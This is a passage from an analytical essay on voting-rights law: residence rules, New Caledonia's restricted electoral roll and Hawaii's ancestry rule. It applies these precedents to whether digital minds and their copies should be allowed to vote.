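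Someone who wants to exclude digital minds can cite *Holt* to show that a state may govern people without giving them a vote in every body that governs them. But Stevens's reason would not apply to digital minds, because Holt's residents still had several other votes and excluded digital minds would have none.

### Citizens who move abroad

Most residence rules move a person's vote from one place to another. But citizens who leave the country can end up with no national vote, because the new country usually allows only its own citizens to vote in national elections.

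Harry Shindler, a British army veteran, retired to Italy with his wife in 1982. Britain let citizens abroad vote for 15 years after they left, so he eventually lost his vote. Lappin's *Right to vote for nonresident citizens in Europe* notes that Shindler still had family in Britain and received a state pension, on which he paid British tax. He argued that the limit had disenfranchised him completely. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation in *Case of Shindler v. the United Kingdom* (2013). According to Voters Without Borders' *Shindler v. the United Kingdom*, the judges gave states a good deal of freedom over the votes of citizens abroad and considered 15 years a substantial period.

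Many writers defend such limits by arguing that people who have left know too little about politics at home, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2013). This resembles Tennessee's argument about newcomers and has the same weakness, since nobody tests what the people who stayed know. A British court gave a different reason in 2016, when it upheld the 15-year limit against citizens living elsewhere in the EU who wanted to vote in the referendum on leaving it. The court reasoned that the limit aimed to test the strength of a citizen's links with Britain over a significant period (UK Human Rights Blog, *Ex-pats challenge to the EU referendum voting rules*, 2016). Yet these citizens had a very strong claim under the all-affected principle, because the result could affect their own right to live and work where they were.

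Canada let citizens living abroad vote for only five years after they left. Gillian Frank and Jamie Duong had gone to the United States to study and said they would return when they found suitable jobs. They had passed the five-year limit, so they could not vote in the 2011 federal election. The government conceded that the limit infringed their right to vote but argued that it was justified. Five of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges rejected this argument in *Frank v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2019), although one of them, Justice Rowe, said that a residence requirement could be constitutional in other circumstances.

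The government had argued that Canadian laws do not affect citizens abroad. According to BLG (2019), a Canadian law firm, the majority answered that tax, criminal and citizenship laws often do. The majority also saw no connection between the length of someone's absence and their commitment to Canada, and no justification for choosing five years. It found the government's comparison with similar limits in other countries unhelpful. An appeal to other countries' practice later also failed in the New Zealand voting-age case.

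The majority was right that the limit excluded people with strong ties to Canada, but it was less convincing about how far Canada's laws reach. Most of the laws that Frank and Duong had to obey in a normal week were American. Their better complaint is that they were not American citizens, so they probably could not vote in the country whose laws they mostly lived under.

Slaw's *Frank v. Canada (Attorney General)* reports that the Canadian dissenters mentioned three-year-olds. The Canadian constitution gives every citizen the right to vote, and the dissenters apparently meant that some limits on that right are too obvious to need defending. The Slaw article favours making the government justify every limit, even obvious ones. This seems right, because a government can justify excluding three-year-olds in a sentence.

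Both countries' legislatures eventually removed their time limits on voting from abroad. Canada's parliament removed its five-year limit before the judgment, which confirmed the vote for about one million people, according to York University's *One Million Potential New Voters* (2019). Britain had won its case, but Boris Johnson promised Shindler that he would repeal the 15-year limit, and Parliament did so in the Elections Act 2022. Since January 2024, British citizens who once lived in the country have been able to register from abroad however long ago they left. They vote in the constituency where they were last registered or, if they never registered, where they last lived.

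### An exclusion that ends with a move

Residence is the easiest of the three accepted limits to satisfy. A 15-year-old must wait three years to vote, and a foreigner needs the state's permission to naturalise, but an American citizen who wants to vote in Tennessee can rent a flat in Nashville and register within weeks. She needs nobody's approval, because she has a constitutional right to move from one state to another.

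This makes the limit easier to defend. Existing voters cannot use an ordinary residence rule to exclude a group permanently, since anyone in the group can move in. A rule that burdens people so little also needs less justification. The defence is weaker when moving is hard. Someone in Holt could get a vote in Tuscaloosa by moving three miles, but Shindler would have had to leave the country where he had lived since he retired.

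Residence rules are too easy to satisfy to select for informed or loyal voters, and after *Dunn* American states may not use long waiting periods for that purpose. Their main effect is to assign each voter to a district. If Texas had won, the sergeant could presumably have gone on voting in Alabama. The rules become hard to defend when they leave someone with no vote in any national election, as Britain's did to Shindler.

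A bar on voting by digital minds would go further than residence rules, because it would leave every digital mind with no vote of any kind. People accept residence rules largely because they can escape them, but a digital mind that moved from Texas to Tennessee or from Britain to Italy would still be digital and so still be barred. This difference weakens residence rules as a precedent for the bar.

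### Whether *Carrington* protects copies

Texas lost *Carrington* with an argument much like the one used to defend barring digital minds from voting. The decision protects American citizens who live in the state, so it would not apply to digital minds unless they were citizens. But its reasoning might apply, and there are serious arguments both ways.

Defenders of the bar can say that they object to manufacturing voters, however the copies vote. The army could only move existing voters to Texas, and the sergeant would have had to give up his vote in Alabama to get one in El Paso. A copy's vote, by contrast, is an additional one. Stuffing a ballot box is wrong whichever candidate benefits, and paying for 1,500,000 new voters may be wrong for the same reason.

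The reply is that people worry about the number of copies only because they predict that the copies would vote alike. Texas made a similar prediction about soldiers under one commander, and the Supreme Court did not let the state exclude them on that basis.

Suppose everyone knew that the 1,500,000 copies in the copying example would split exactly in half in every election, leaving the decision to the human majority. Most people would probably be much less worried, even though each human voter's share of the electorate would still fall from one in 1,000,000 to one in 2,500,000. Dilution also happens whenever a large group of teenagers comes of age, and nobody thinks that is a reason to keep them from voting. The critics of the bar therefore seem to be right that the danger comes mostly from copies voting alike, rather than from their manufactured numbers.

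Not every rule about copies is like the Texas rule. The Court objected to excluding residents out of "fear of the political views of a particular group". A law against voting twice stops one person's decision from counting twice, whatever their views. If a thousand new copies reach the same decision because they are still the same mind in every way that matters, a law that gives them one vote between them has a similar purpose. It would apply whether or not they agreed with the majority. Texas could not defend its rule this way, because its soldiers had grown up separately and could ignore their commander in the polling booth.

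This argument gets weaker as the copies lead separate lives and come to disagree. After twenty years they might be no more alike than the members of a close-knit church, and no court would make those members share one vote. So the reasoning in *Carrington* seems to permit a rule that treats recent copies as one voter, as long as each copy can later show that it has become independent.

The bar is much harder to reconcile with *Carrington*. It would exclude an emulation that nobody had copied and, like the Texas rule, would ignore any evidence the emulation could offer. A registrar could instead ask how many copies of a mind exist and who controls them, much as Texas officials asked students whether they really lived there. Someone could still copy the emulation 30,000 times the day after it registered, but the state could then refuse to register the new copies, or suspend the emulation's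 own vote until it had checked the copies.

### Where a digital mind lives

A state that gave digital minds the vote would also have to assign each one to a district. The footnotes to *Dunn* describe how Tennessee did this for people. A resident had to intend to stay indefinitely and show it outwardly, such as by having a home, a job, a registered car or property. A digital mind could have that intention, and perhaps own property if the law allowed it, but it would not live in a house.

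For a digital mind, the closest thing to physical presence is the location of its hardware. But an operator might move a mind to a data centre in another state overnight because electricity was cheaper there, or run it in two places at once. A district with a large data centre could also acquire more digital voters than human ones, even though the minds might have no connection to the people living there. States have faced a milder form of this problem with soldiers. Georgia's constitution, which the *Carrington* opinion quotes, provided that soldiers did not become voters just because the army had stationed them in the state. Some other states distinguished between soldiers who lived on a base and those who had homes in the community. A state could similarly decide that running on a server in a district does not by itself make a mind a resident. It should not treat a data centre as outside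 the state, which is close to what Maryland tried with its research campus.

The owner's address would be a more stable basis for residence than the location of the hardware. But a company could then choose where its minds voted by choosing where to register its office, and a mind that nobody owned would have no address. The rule also has an unattractive precedent in English and American law, which long treated a wife's legal home as her husband's, even if she lived somewhere else.

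A third possibility is the place where the mind works. A digital mind that teaches at one school has an obvious connection with the surrounding district and a reason to care how its council runs it. But one that answers customers' questions from all over the country has no particular place of work. Place of work is also not the usual test for humans, since the sergeant worked in New Mexico and the Court said he should vote in Texas. It still seems the best of the three for minds with a local job, because it reflects a connection with the district's people instead of with a machine or an owner.

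Any of these tests would be easier to exploit with copies than with people. Suppose one district of the state in the copying example has 20,000 human voters and receives 30,000 copies, which then hold 60 per cent of the vote there. A 30-day residence rule would delay their majority by a month, and Arizona's rule by 50 days. Officials could use the time to check that the copies existed and had registered only once, but they would find no fraud, because the copies would be residents under the state's test. A waiting period of a year, or of ten years like France's in New Caledonia, would only delay the result longer.

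A thirty-day residence requirement is enough for human voters partly because moving house is expensive. Few people would give up a home and a job to swing a council election, and a party that wanted 30,000 supporters to move would have to find them somewhere to live. The cost of moving prevents most of what Tennessee called "colonization", which leaves little for the residence rule to prevent. For digital minds, moving might cost almost nothing. If councils held their elections on different dates, the same 30,000 copies could win one district in March and another in May. They would have to lie about intending to stay, but a registrar would find the lie hard to prove.

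Districts also reduce the number of copies that someone would need to control the state. If the 1,000,000 human voters are divided into 50 districts of 20,000, and each district elects one member of the legislature, winning 26 districts gives a majority. If every human votes against the copies' candidates, winning those districts takes 20,001 copies in each, or 520,026 altogether. The copies would then control the legislature while making up about 34 per cent of the state's electorate. If humans in every district split 52 to 48 against the copies' candidates, 801 copies in each of the 26 districts would be enough, or 20,826 altogether.

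A state could prevent this concentration by assigning digital minds to districts by lot, wherever they ran or worked. Each of the 50 districts would then get about 10,400 of the 520,026 copies, and human voters, if united, would win every seat. With 1,500,000 copies the lottery would not help, because each district would get about 30,000 of them, enough to hold about 60 per cent of its vote.

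## New Caledonia's restricted electorate and Hawaii's ancestry rule

Some governments have limited the vote to protect an indigenous people whom newcomers outnumbered. In New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, most people who arrived after November 1998 cannot vote in the main local elections, however long they stay. International bodies accepted early versions of this rule. Hawaii let only descendants of the people who lived there in 1778 vote for one of its public boards, until the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the restriction.

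### New Caledonia's three rolls

France annexed New Caledonia in 1853 and sent convicts there, followed by free settlers. By the 1970s the indigenous people, the Kanak, were a minority, partly as a result of deliberate policy. Tahiti Infos' *Nouvelle-Calédonie : attirer de nouveaux habitants, enjeu économique et politique* (2026) describes a 1972 circular in which the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, recommended settling outsiders in the territory to counter demands for independence. At the 2019 census about 41 per cent of the population identified as Kanak.

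Violence between supporters and opponents of independence in the 1980s led to a peace agreement in 1988. It promised a vote on independence ten years later, open only to people who had lived in New Caledonia since 1988. In 1998, the parties negotiated the Nouméa Accord instead of holding that vote. In *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à la Nouvelle-Calédonie*, a report to the French National Assembly, Gosselin (2026) writes that 71 per cent of those voting approved the Accord. It began a 20-year transition in which France would gradually hand over powers, with up to three referendums on independence at the end.

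The territory has had three electoral rolls since then. French citizens on the general roll vote for the president, the National Assembly, the European Parliament and their town councils. Voters on a narrower roll elect the three provincial assemblies, some of whose members also form the Congress, New Caledonia's own legislature. A third roll was used for the independence referendums. Someone who fails the conditions for the provincial roll can therefore still vote in several other elections.

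People who had lived in New Caledonia from 1988 to 1998 could join the provincial roll at once. Others needed ten years' residence and a place on an "annex list" of voters who did not yet qualify. The law of 1999 left it unclear whether this meant the list as it stood at each election or the list drawn up in November 1998. The Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest civil court, recalls that the Constitutional Council chose the list at each election in March 1999. Under that reading, a teacher who arrived in 2000 could vote from 2010. In February 2007 the French parliament amended the constitution to impose the 1998 list, which meant she could never vote. Gosselin explains that this change, known as the freeze, was meant to preserve the political balance of the Accord until the referendums were over.

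The annex list held 8,868 people in 1998, or 7.9 per cent of the general roll. By 2018 it had grown to 41,660, or 19.9 per cent, partly because officials had registered many people automatically before the first referendum. A second report to the Assembly, *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant régularisation des natifs* (Gosselin, 2026), gives 37,492 for 2026, or 17.1 per cent. These are shares of registered French voters, so they leave out children and foreigners.

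The freeze also excluded people who were not newcomers, including some of the Kanak it was meant to protect. Children of someone who could vote in 1998 qualified, but grandchildren often did not. Of the 37,492 people excluded from voting for New Caledonia's legislature in 2026, 10,569 had been born in the territory, and 4,145 of those had customary civil status, the separate legal status of Kanak people.

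### *Gillot* and *Py*

Two international bodies examined New Caledonia's restrictions before the freeze. In *Gillot v. France* (2002), 21 French citizens living in the territory complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They objected to the ten-year residence condition for the 1998 vote on the Accord and to the rules for the later independence referendums. People could qualify for those referendums through 20 years' residence by the end of 2014, but anyone who arrived after 1994 would need another connection to the territory, such as birth there. The complainants thought that the periods were far too long and that the rules favoured Kanak voters.

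The Committee rejected the complaint. It read the right to vote together with the right of peoples to self-determination, and concluded that France could limit a vote on the territory's future to people with strong enough ties to it. It reasoned that length of residence measured those ties regardless of a person's ethnic origin. But it accepted the criteria only for votes that were part of a self-determination process.

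The European Court of Human Rights considered the provincial roll in *Py v. France* (2005). Benoît Py had moved from mainland France to teach at the university in Nouméa, and could not vote in the 1999 provincial elections because he had not lived in New Caledonia for ten years. The Court thought that ten years might seem disproportionate, but found no violation because the European Convention allows "local requirements" in overseas territories. New Caledonia was in a transitional phase that might end in full sovereignty, and the restriction had helped to calm a bloody conflict.

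The second reason is uncomfortable because it makes a limit on the vote easier to justify where people have fought over it. But it is hard to dismiss, since those who signed the Accord were trying to end a conflict that had killed dozens of people.

Neither decision covers the freeze. When the European Court ruled, a newcomer in Py's position could still join the provincial roll after ten years. The Human Rights Committee accepted a fixed cutoff date, but only for referendums, of which there could be at most three. The cases therefore give less support than their outcomes suggest for permanently excluding newcomers from electing an ordinary legislature.

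### The attempt to reopen the roll

New Caledonians rejected independence with 56.7 per cent of the vote in 2018 and 53.3 per cent in 2020. The main pro-independence parties called for a boycott of the third referendum, held in December 2021 during the pandemic. Turnout fell to about 44 per cent, and 96 per cent voted against independence. The freeze remained in place after this vote formally ended the process that was supposed to justify it.

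In January 2024 the French government introduced a constitutional amendment to admit to New Caledonia's provincial electorate anyone on the general roll who was born in the territory or had lived there for ten years. Gosselin reports that this would have added about 25,800 voters, slightly fewer than half of them born there, and enlarged the electorate by about 14.5 per cent. Rioting began on 13 May, while the National Assembly was considering the bill. Fourteen people died, several hundred were injured, and the territory's economy shrank by 13.5 per cent that year. Both chambers had approved the amendment, but President Macron suspended it in June. The prime minister abandoned it that autumn (PINA, *New Caledonia’s controversial constitutional reform will not go ahead*, 2024).

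Residents who had paid local taxes for 25 years but could not vote for the legislature that set them had a good complaint. But the pro-independence side had agreed to the Accord partly because of the restricted roll, and the government was changing that roll without their consent. Decloitre (2026) reports in *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll* that Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence member of the National Assembly, argued that nobody could alter the roll without the agreement of the colonised people. According to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, he added that agreement was possible, and that the FLNKS, the main pro-independence alliance, had already accepted a proposal to admit people born in the territory. The dispute was therefore partly about who had the right to change the rule.

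In July 2025 the parties signed an agreement at Bougival, near Paris. It would have created a State of New Caledonia within France, with its own nationality and a wider provincial electorate. The FLNKS soon withdrew its support. The French Senate passed a bill to carry out the agreement, but the National Assembly rejected it on 2 April 2026. Canayer (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs*, treats that rejection as the failure of the whole process.

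Court challenges to the roll also failed. The Constitutional Council upheld it in September 2025. That December the Cour de cassation (2025) dismissed a man's appeal under the European Convention on Human Rights, because treaties do not override the constitution in French courts and the freeze is part of the constitution. A ruling against France by the European Court of Human Rights could still embarrass the country. Decloitre (2026), in *New Caledonia provincial elections set for June*, reports that Sonia Backès, a leading opponent of independence, mentioned plans to seek one.

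In May 2026, Parliament made a smaller change, adding people born in New Caledonia who were already on the general roll to the restricted electorate. The National Assembly approved it by 386 votes to 127 (El Baghouani, *France : le Parlement adopte l’élargissement du corps électoral en Nouvelle-Calédonie*, 2026). The Constitutional Council accepted the change because birth in the territory is evidence of long-term settlement and the other restrictions would remain. About 1,700 long-term spouses of qualified voters were still excluded. The change added 10,519 people before the election of 28 June (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois*, 2026), leaving about 27,000 excluded.

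Nobody could be sure which side these new voters would help. According to DNC's *Les effets politiques de l'intégration des natifs* (2026), 87 per cent of them lived in the South, the province that opponents of independence govern, but it is risky to infer a political trend from the figures.

There was no wider settlement by late November 2026. The overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, told Tjibaou that New Caledonia's politicians had not wanted to resume talks on its future. She said the government would propose changes to the organic law, the special statute on the territory's institutions, which parliament had already amended in May (DNC's *La ministre répond à Emmanuel Tjibaou*). Immigration was also an issue again. The territory had lost 7,000 inhabitants between 2019 and 2025, and the South Province was advertising for newcomers in the Paris metro. Tahiti Infos reports that pro-independence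 members of the province's assembly wanted the campaign suspended until the territory's future was settled. Backès denied any plan for a settler colony and said New Caledonia needed people to survive. Both concerns are reasonable, and the new arrivals at least cannot change who controls the Congress while the freeze lasts.

### *Rice v. Cayetano*

Native Hawaiians also became a minority in their own islands. American and European businessmen overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893 with the help of U.S. marines, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. In 1978 the state's voters, most of whom were not of Hawaiian descent, approved a constitutional amendment creating the Office of Hawaiian Affairs to manage money and programmes for the indigenous population. Only "Hawaiians" could elect its nine trustees. State law defined "Hawaiians" as descendants of the people who lived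 on the islands in 1778, when Captain Cook arrived.

Harold Rice was a rancher whose family had lived in Hawaii since before annexation, but none of his ancestors had been there in 1778. He sued, and in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two. The Fifteenth Amendment forbids states to deny citizens the vote because of race. Hawaii's law did not mention race, but Justice Kennedy wrote that it used ancestry as a proxy for race.

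Hawaii offered three defences. First, it compared Native Hawaiians to American Indian tribes, which can exclude outsiders from their elections. Kennedy answered that a tribe runs its own elections as a separate government, whereas this was an election for a state office. Second, Hawaii relied on cases that let landowners alone elect the boards of certain water districts. Kennedy thought those cases relaxed the rule of one person, one vote but did not permit racial limits. Third, the state argued that trustees should answer to the people they serve. Kennedy objected that the voters and the beneficiaries were not quite the same group, and he found it demeaning to suppose that citizens of one race are better qualified than others to vote on certain matters.

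Justices Breyer and Souter agreed only with the result. They thought an electorate more like a tribe might be a different case, but Hawaii had defined its voters too loosely. A person could vote with a single Hawaiian ancestor nine generations back, which would make them less than one five-hundredth Hawaiian.

Justice Stevens dissented, and Justice Ginsburg agreed with most of his reasoning. He wrote that the United States had long accepted special duties towards indigenous peoples whose land and self-government it had taken, and that Hawaii was trying to give some of that self-government back. He found it ironic to refuse this to Native Hawaiians for lacking a government of their own when the United States had helped to remove it. He seems right about the history, but the Fifteenth Amendment has no exception for good motives, and it would be hard to write one that later legislatures could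 not misuse. The decision opened the trustees' elections to every registered voter in Hawaii, so people outside the indigenous community now make up most of the electorate for its own office.

### *Davis v. Guam*

Guam, an American territory in the western Pacific, planned a vote on whether to seek independence, statehood or a looser association with the United States. Only "native inhabitants" could vote. The law defined them as people who had become U.S. citizens under the 1950 act that organised Guam's government, and their descendants. Arnold Davis, a resident who did not qualify, challenged the rule, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in *Davis v. Guam* (2019).

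Guam's lawyers argued that its rule identified a colonised people by a legal event, not by race. The judges rejected this argument because nearly everyone who had gained citizenship in 1950 belonged to Guam's indigenous people, the Chamorro, and Guam had earlier used a very similar definition under the name "Chamorro". The judges also applied the Fifteenth Amendment to the vote, even though its result could not by itself change Guam's status.

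Guam's planned vote, like the ones in *Gillot*, concerned the future of a territory that the United Nations lists as not yet self-governing. New Caledonia let people qualify through long residence, while someone who had moved to Guam from California in 1951 could live there for 70 years without qualifying. The Human Rights Committee applied a treaty that begins with the right of peoples to self-determination, whereas the American judges applied a constitution that bans racial limits on voting and contains no such right. Anyone who cites *Gillot* to defend barring digital minds from voting should therefore expect critics to cite *Davis*.

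### When the protected people makes the rule

Humans who fear copying might compare themselves to the Kanak. A government sent settlers to New Caledonia partly to outnumber the people who wanted independence, and a company or a foreign state might make the 1,500,000 copies in the copying example for a similar reason. Defenders of the bar can add that the Kanak got their protection only after they had become a minority. Humans can see the danger coming, and it would be odd to make them lose an election to the copies before letting them act.

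Timing matters because a group that has already been outvoted needs the help of the new majority, or of somebody stronger, to get protection. New Caledonia's restrictions could survive because France had final authority over the local electorate. Humans outvoted by digital minds would have no comparable authority to appeal to.

The comparison is much weaker on power. The Kanak could not have imposed the restricted roll; the French state and the main settler party agreed to it. The voters of Hawaii, most of them not Hawaiian, likewise gave up their say over the Office of Hawaiian Affairs. In both places a stronger group accepted a limit that protected a weaker one. Humans who barred digital minds would keep every vote for themselves. They would probably also control the hardware on which the excluded minds run, and a mind that others can alter or switch off is in a worse position than any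 settler.

New Caledonia's earlier history has a closer parallel to excluding digital minds. France did not let all adult Kanak vote until 1957. The ruling group restricted the vote to avoid being outvoted by the people it ruled, and nobody now defends that as protecting a people.

If digital minds came to run most of the economy and the army, humans could become the weaker group and would have a better claim to special protection. Even so, the precedents support something narrower than the bar. People excluded from New Caledonia's provincial roll still vote for the president of France and for their mayor, and Hawaii's rule covered a single office. A state could similarly let digital minds vote in most elections and give a separately elected human body a veto over a few matters, such as the supply of food or the use of land. The more matters the veto covered, the closer this arrangement would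 be to the bar, and human voters would be tempted to extend the list.

It is also unclear which people such a rule would protect. Suppose engineers emulate a Kanak woman from the island of Lifou. The emulation remembers her childhood and speaks her language, Drehu. A human pensioner who moved from Paris last year has neither the memories nor the language. If the purpose is to let a people decide its own future, the emulation seems to have the better claim to a vote. Yet the rule would exclude it and let the pensioner vote as soon as he met the requirements for humans.

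### Residence, ancestry and being digital

The Human Rights Committee accepted New Caledonia's rules partly because it distinguished length of residence from ethnic origin. People gain residence by moving somewhere and staying, but they have their ancestry from birth. Being digital is more like ancestry, because a digital mind is digital from the moment it first runs, can do nothing to change that, and passes the trait on to every copy.

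A residence rule can also turn into an ancestry rule. For someone born on the mainland in 2005, a place on the frozen provincial roll depended on where his parents had been living in 1998, much as Latvian citizenship in 1991 depended on whether a person's ancestors had been citizens before the war. A date that excludes everyone who comes later, and that they can do nothing about, works as a rule about origins, so a state that wrote such a date into its law instead of the word "digital" would still face the objection to the ancestry rule in *Rice*.

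The ruling in *Rice* would not directly invalidate a ban on voting by digital minds. The Fifteenth Amendment protects citizens, and being digital is not a race, since engineers could emulate people of any race. But the amendment also forbids denying the vote because of "previous condition of servitude", which meant slavery. If a legislature gave citizenship but not the vote to digital minds that companies had owned and made to work, the minds' lawyers could argue that "digital" was a proxy for former servitude, just as descent from Hawaii's inhabitants in 1778 was a proxy for race. A court might well answer that the amendment was written for human beings.

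Defenders of excluding digital minds can reply that ancestry has no bearing on how someone votes, whereas being digital makes mass copying possible. But ancestry was also relevant in *Rice*, because the trustees managed assets for people of that ancestry, and seven justices still would not let the state use it to restrict the vote. The reply also does not justify excluding an emulation that has not been copied, which would have much the same complaint as the sergeant in *Carrington*.

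The dissent does not help the defenders much either. Stevens would have upheld a rule based on ancestry because it gave something back to a people who had lost their land and their government. Digital minds have not taken either from humans. A forecast that they will may be a good reason to regulate copying, but Stevens relied on a loss that had already happened.

A rule closer to residence would depend on each mind's own ties, such as how long it had run separately under the state's laws and whether it had worked with people there. Copies made on the same day would then not all qualify at once, whereas under a simple waiting period they would.

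### A cut-off date for copies

Suppose the state in the copying example passes a law giving digital minds the vote only if they were already running on 1 January 2030. The original mind qualifies, but all 1,500,000 copies are made later, so their share of the electorate is permanently 0 per cent. Under New Caledonia's original ten-year condition, the copies' share would be 0 per cent for ten years and then 60 per cent.

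The advantage of the fixed date is that nobody can gain votes by making copies after it. It also doesn't disqualify a voter merely for being digital. The drawback is that later copies can never qualify, and their number can keep growing. At the start they would make up 60 per cent of all the humans and digital minds who would otherwise be voters. If their number doubled three times, to 12,000,000, they would make up about 92 per cent. In New Caledonia the excluded share never reached 20 per cent, yet in 2023 the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on its bills, concluded that the effects of the freeze would in time exceed what the Nouméa Accord required.

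A law could soften the rule by admitting the descendants of the first voters, as New Caledonia admits many of its voters' children. That works for humans because they have few children, who take 18 years to grow up. Gosselin puts the provincial roll's average growth at about 2 per cent a year. If every copy counted as a child of the original mind, all 1,500,000 would qualify and the cut-off would exclude none of them. If no copies counted, the digital electorate could only shrink as old minds stopped running, and the rule would eventually exclude as completely as the bar does. Moutchou gave the Assembly a similar warning about the freeze, saying nobody had intended it to gradually extinguish the electorate.

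Calling the cut-off transitional would not be enough to bring it within *Gillot* or *Py*. New Caledonia's transition had a planned length and up to three referendums at the end. A state facing copies would need an equally definite period and purpose, such as ten years to build a register of copies and the firms that control them, or to negotiate a settlement with digital minds that represented their interests. It might be reasonable to admit no new copies during those years.

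Even an exclusion with a definite plan for ending it may not end on time. By the end of 2026, five years after the last referendum, the freeze still applied to most of the people it had originally excluded. Sénateurs CRCE (2025), a statement from a communist-led group in the French Senate, welcomed the Constitutional Council's decision to uphold the roll on the ground that it rests on provisions with no time limit. Its next sentence bases the roll on the Accord's transitional provisions, which are still in force. Both descriptions may be correct in French law, but a transition that can last indefinitely gives the excluded residents very little.

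People who benefit from a temporary rule can also gain by delaying its replacement. Moutchou warned the Assembly that, as time passed, some might come to treat waiting or deadlock as a strategy. Human voters would be even more tempted to delay, because a fixed cut-off would let them keep almost all the votes by doing nothing. It would help if the law set an expiry date from the start and required a new decision, with published reasons, to extend the rule. But the same human electorate would choose the legislators who made that decision. In New Caledonia, the French parliament could at least overrule the local parties, and partly did so in May 2026.

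Ending the cut-off would also be dangerous if nobody had dealt with the copying. The 2024 amendment would have enlarged New Caledonia's provincial electorate by 14.5 per cent. If 1,500,000 copies gained the vote on the day the cut-off lapsed, they would enlarge a human electorate of 1,000,000 by 150 per cent. Few legislatures would let that happen. To make the end date believable, the state would have to use the transition to control copying, or to begin admitting copies that had become independent, so that the electorate changed very little when the cut-off ended.

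## A bar on all digital minds

The voting limits in New Caledonia and Hawaii distinguished between groups of human beings. Several American states have started to distinguish between humans and AI systems, but so far this applies only to legal personhood and not to voting.

### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, denying personhood to artificial intelligence in the same sentence as animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Utah's law stops government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. The law also lists land, plants and bodies of water. Judging by these lists, the legislators were thinking at least as much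 about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals as about machines with minds.

Newer bills focus on AI. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Cody Maynard, who proposed a ban on AI personhood there, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". In Ohio, Representative Thaddeus Claggett's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems personhood and declare them "nonsentient". A Missouri bill would do the same and bar AI from owning property or holding a corporate post, according to Fox News. The Regulatory Review listed both bills as pending at the end of June 2026, along with others in South Carolina and Washington. Reports conflict on whether Tennessee has enacted its own.

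Legal persons often cannot vote. A company, for example, can sue and own property but cannot vote for the legislature. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the fictional personhood of companies from non-fictional personhood, which suits beings entitled to fundamental rights as full members of society. A digital mind would need non-fictional personhood to vote. A state that denies digital minds both kinds has presumably ruled out the vote as well. This changes little for now, because American states let only citizens vote in state elections and no AI is a citizen.

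Ohio's bill defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that also meets some technical conditions. Suppose engineers in Columbus scan the brain of Ruth, who has voted for two decades, and run an emulation of her while she goes on with her life. Because the emulation is software that simulates human thinking, it would apparently count as AI under the bill. It would then be legally nonsentient, even if it could in fact suffer. The directors of a research group on citizenship complain in News From The States that the bill, unlike Utah's law, rules on a question of metaphysics. They agree with Claggett's argument that even a donkey that could speak would not be human, and so would most people. But if a donkey could discuss the school budget and asked for a vote, the fact that it wasn't human would no longer seem a sufficient reason to refuse.

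*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states with laws against AI personhood have also adopted laws that treat embryos as people. Some supporters of embryo personhood appeal to what an embryo can become, and the article asks how legislators can accept this argument for embryos but reject it for AI, which may also develop. Legislators could consistently answer that their test is membership of the human species, but they would still have to explain why species should be the test.

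### Which properties a voter needs

In their 2022 argument about AI voters, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg point out that democratic associations can have non-human members, such as the towns in a regional federation, and that some theorists want political representation for animals. So anyone who thinks that only humans can belong to a democracy has to argue for it. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg assume that a future AI should have a vote if it resembles humans in every respect that matters to democracy, and ask what those respects are.

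A defender of the bar could reply that being human itself matters, or that it matters that humans design AI systems and use them as tools. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg answer that one AI might design another, and that a system's origin may be irrelevant once it acts independently of its makers. They do not refute the claim about being human, because they have already set it aside by assumption.

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg then ask what each inclusion principle requires. Under the all-affected principle, a voter must have interests that political decisions affect. In a thin sense even a chess program has interests, because it has goals it can fail to reach, and a law that restricts the program affects those goals. If this were enough, chess programs and viruses would already have a claim to vote. They therefore count only interests worthy of political concern. They reject Angell's view that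 these interests belong to beings who can lead an autonomous life, because it would exclude young children's interests from politics altogether. They prefer to count the interests of any being that has conscious experiences. A chess program would then have no claim, but a baby, a pig or an AI that could suffer would have one.

The all-subjected principle depends on what it means for a law to bind someone. If being bound just means having legal duties, a voter needs only legal personality. A legislature can make almost anything a legal person, as New Zealand did with a river, so it could bring today's AI systems into the electorate by statute. On a more demanding reading, the law binds only those over whom the state claims rightful authority, so a voter must also be able to comply with the law and recognise its authority.

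In 2022, even complying with the law looked difficult for machines. A Dutch study had found that self-driving cars would struggle with traffic law because its rules are vague and sometimes conflict. In 2026, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that leading language models can already apply general principles coherently to particular cases, though they also call the models deeply inconstant.

Recognising authority is harder. People avoid jumping off tall buildings because the fall would kill them, but many obey laws, such as the one against murder, at least partly because they think the state has a right to make them. An observer who knew nothing about law would see two similar patterns of behaviour. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg regard the belief that the state has this right as a moral one, which is one reason they doubt that any AI will ever qualify.

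They want a voter to meet the conditions of both principles, and Ruth's emulation would probably meet nearly all of them. If it has experiences, it has interests worthy of concern. It knows Ohio's traffic law as well as Ruth does, and it can believe or doubt that Ohio has a right to govern it. It fails only the condition of legal personality, which Ohio's legislature controls. Dahl's objection to Schumpeter applies here too, since a state could exclude anybody by declining to grant them legal personality.

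### Rawls's two moral powers

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow Rawls, who avoided disputed theories of the mind because he wanted an account of citizens that people of different religions and philosophies could all accept. They therefore would not ask whether Ruth's emulation has experiences. Rawls relied on two capacities, which he called the moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them, and keeping to them for their own sake. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's life go well.

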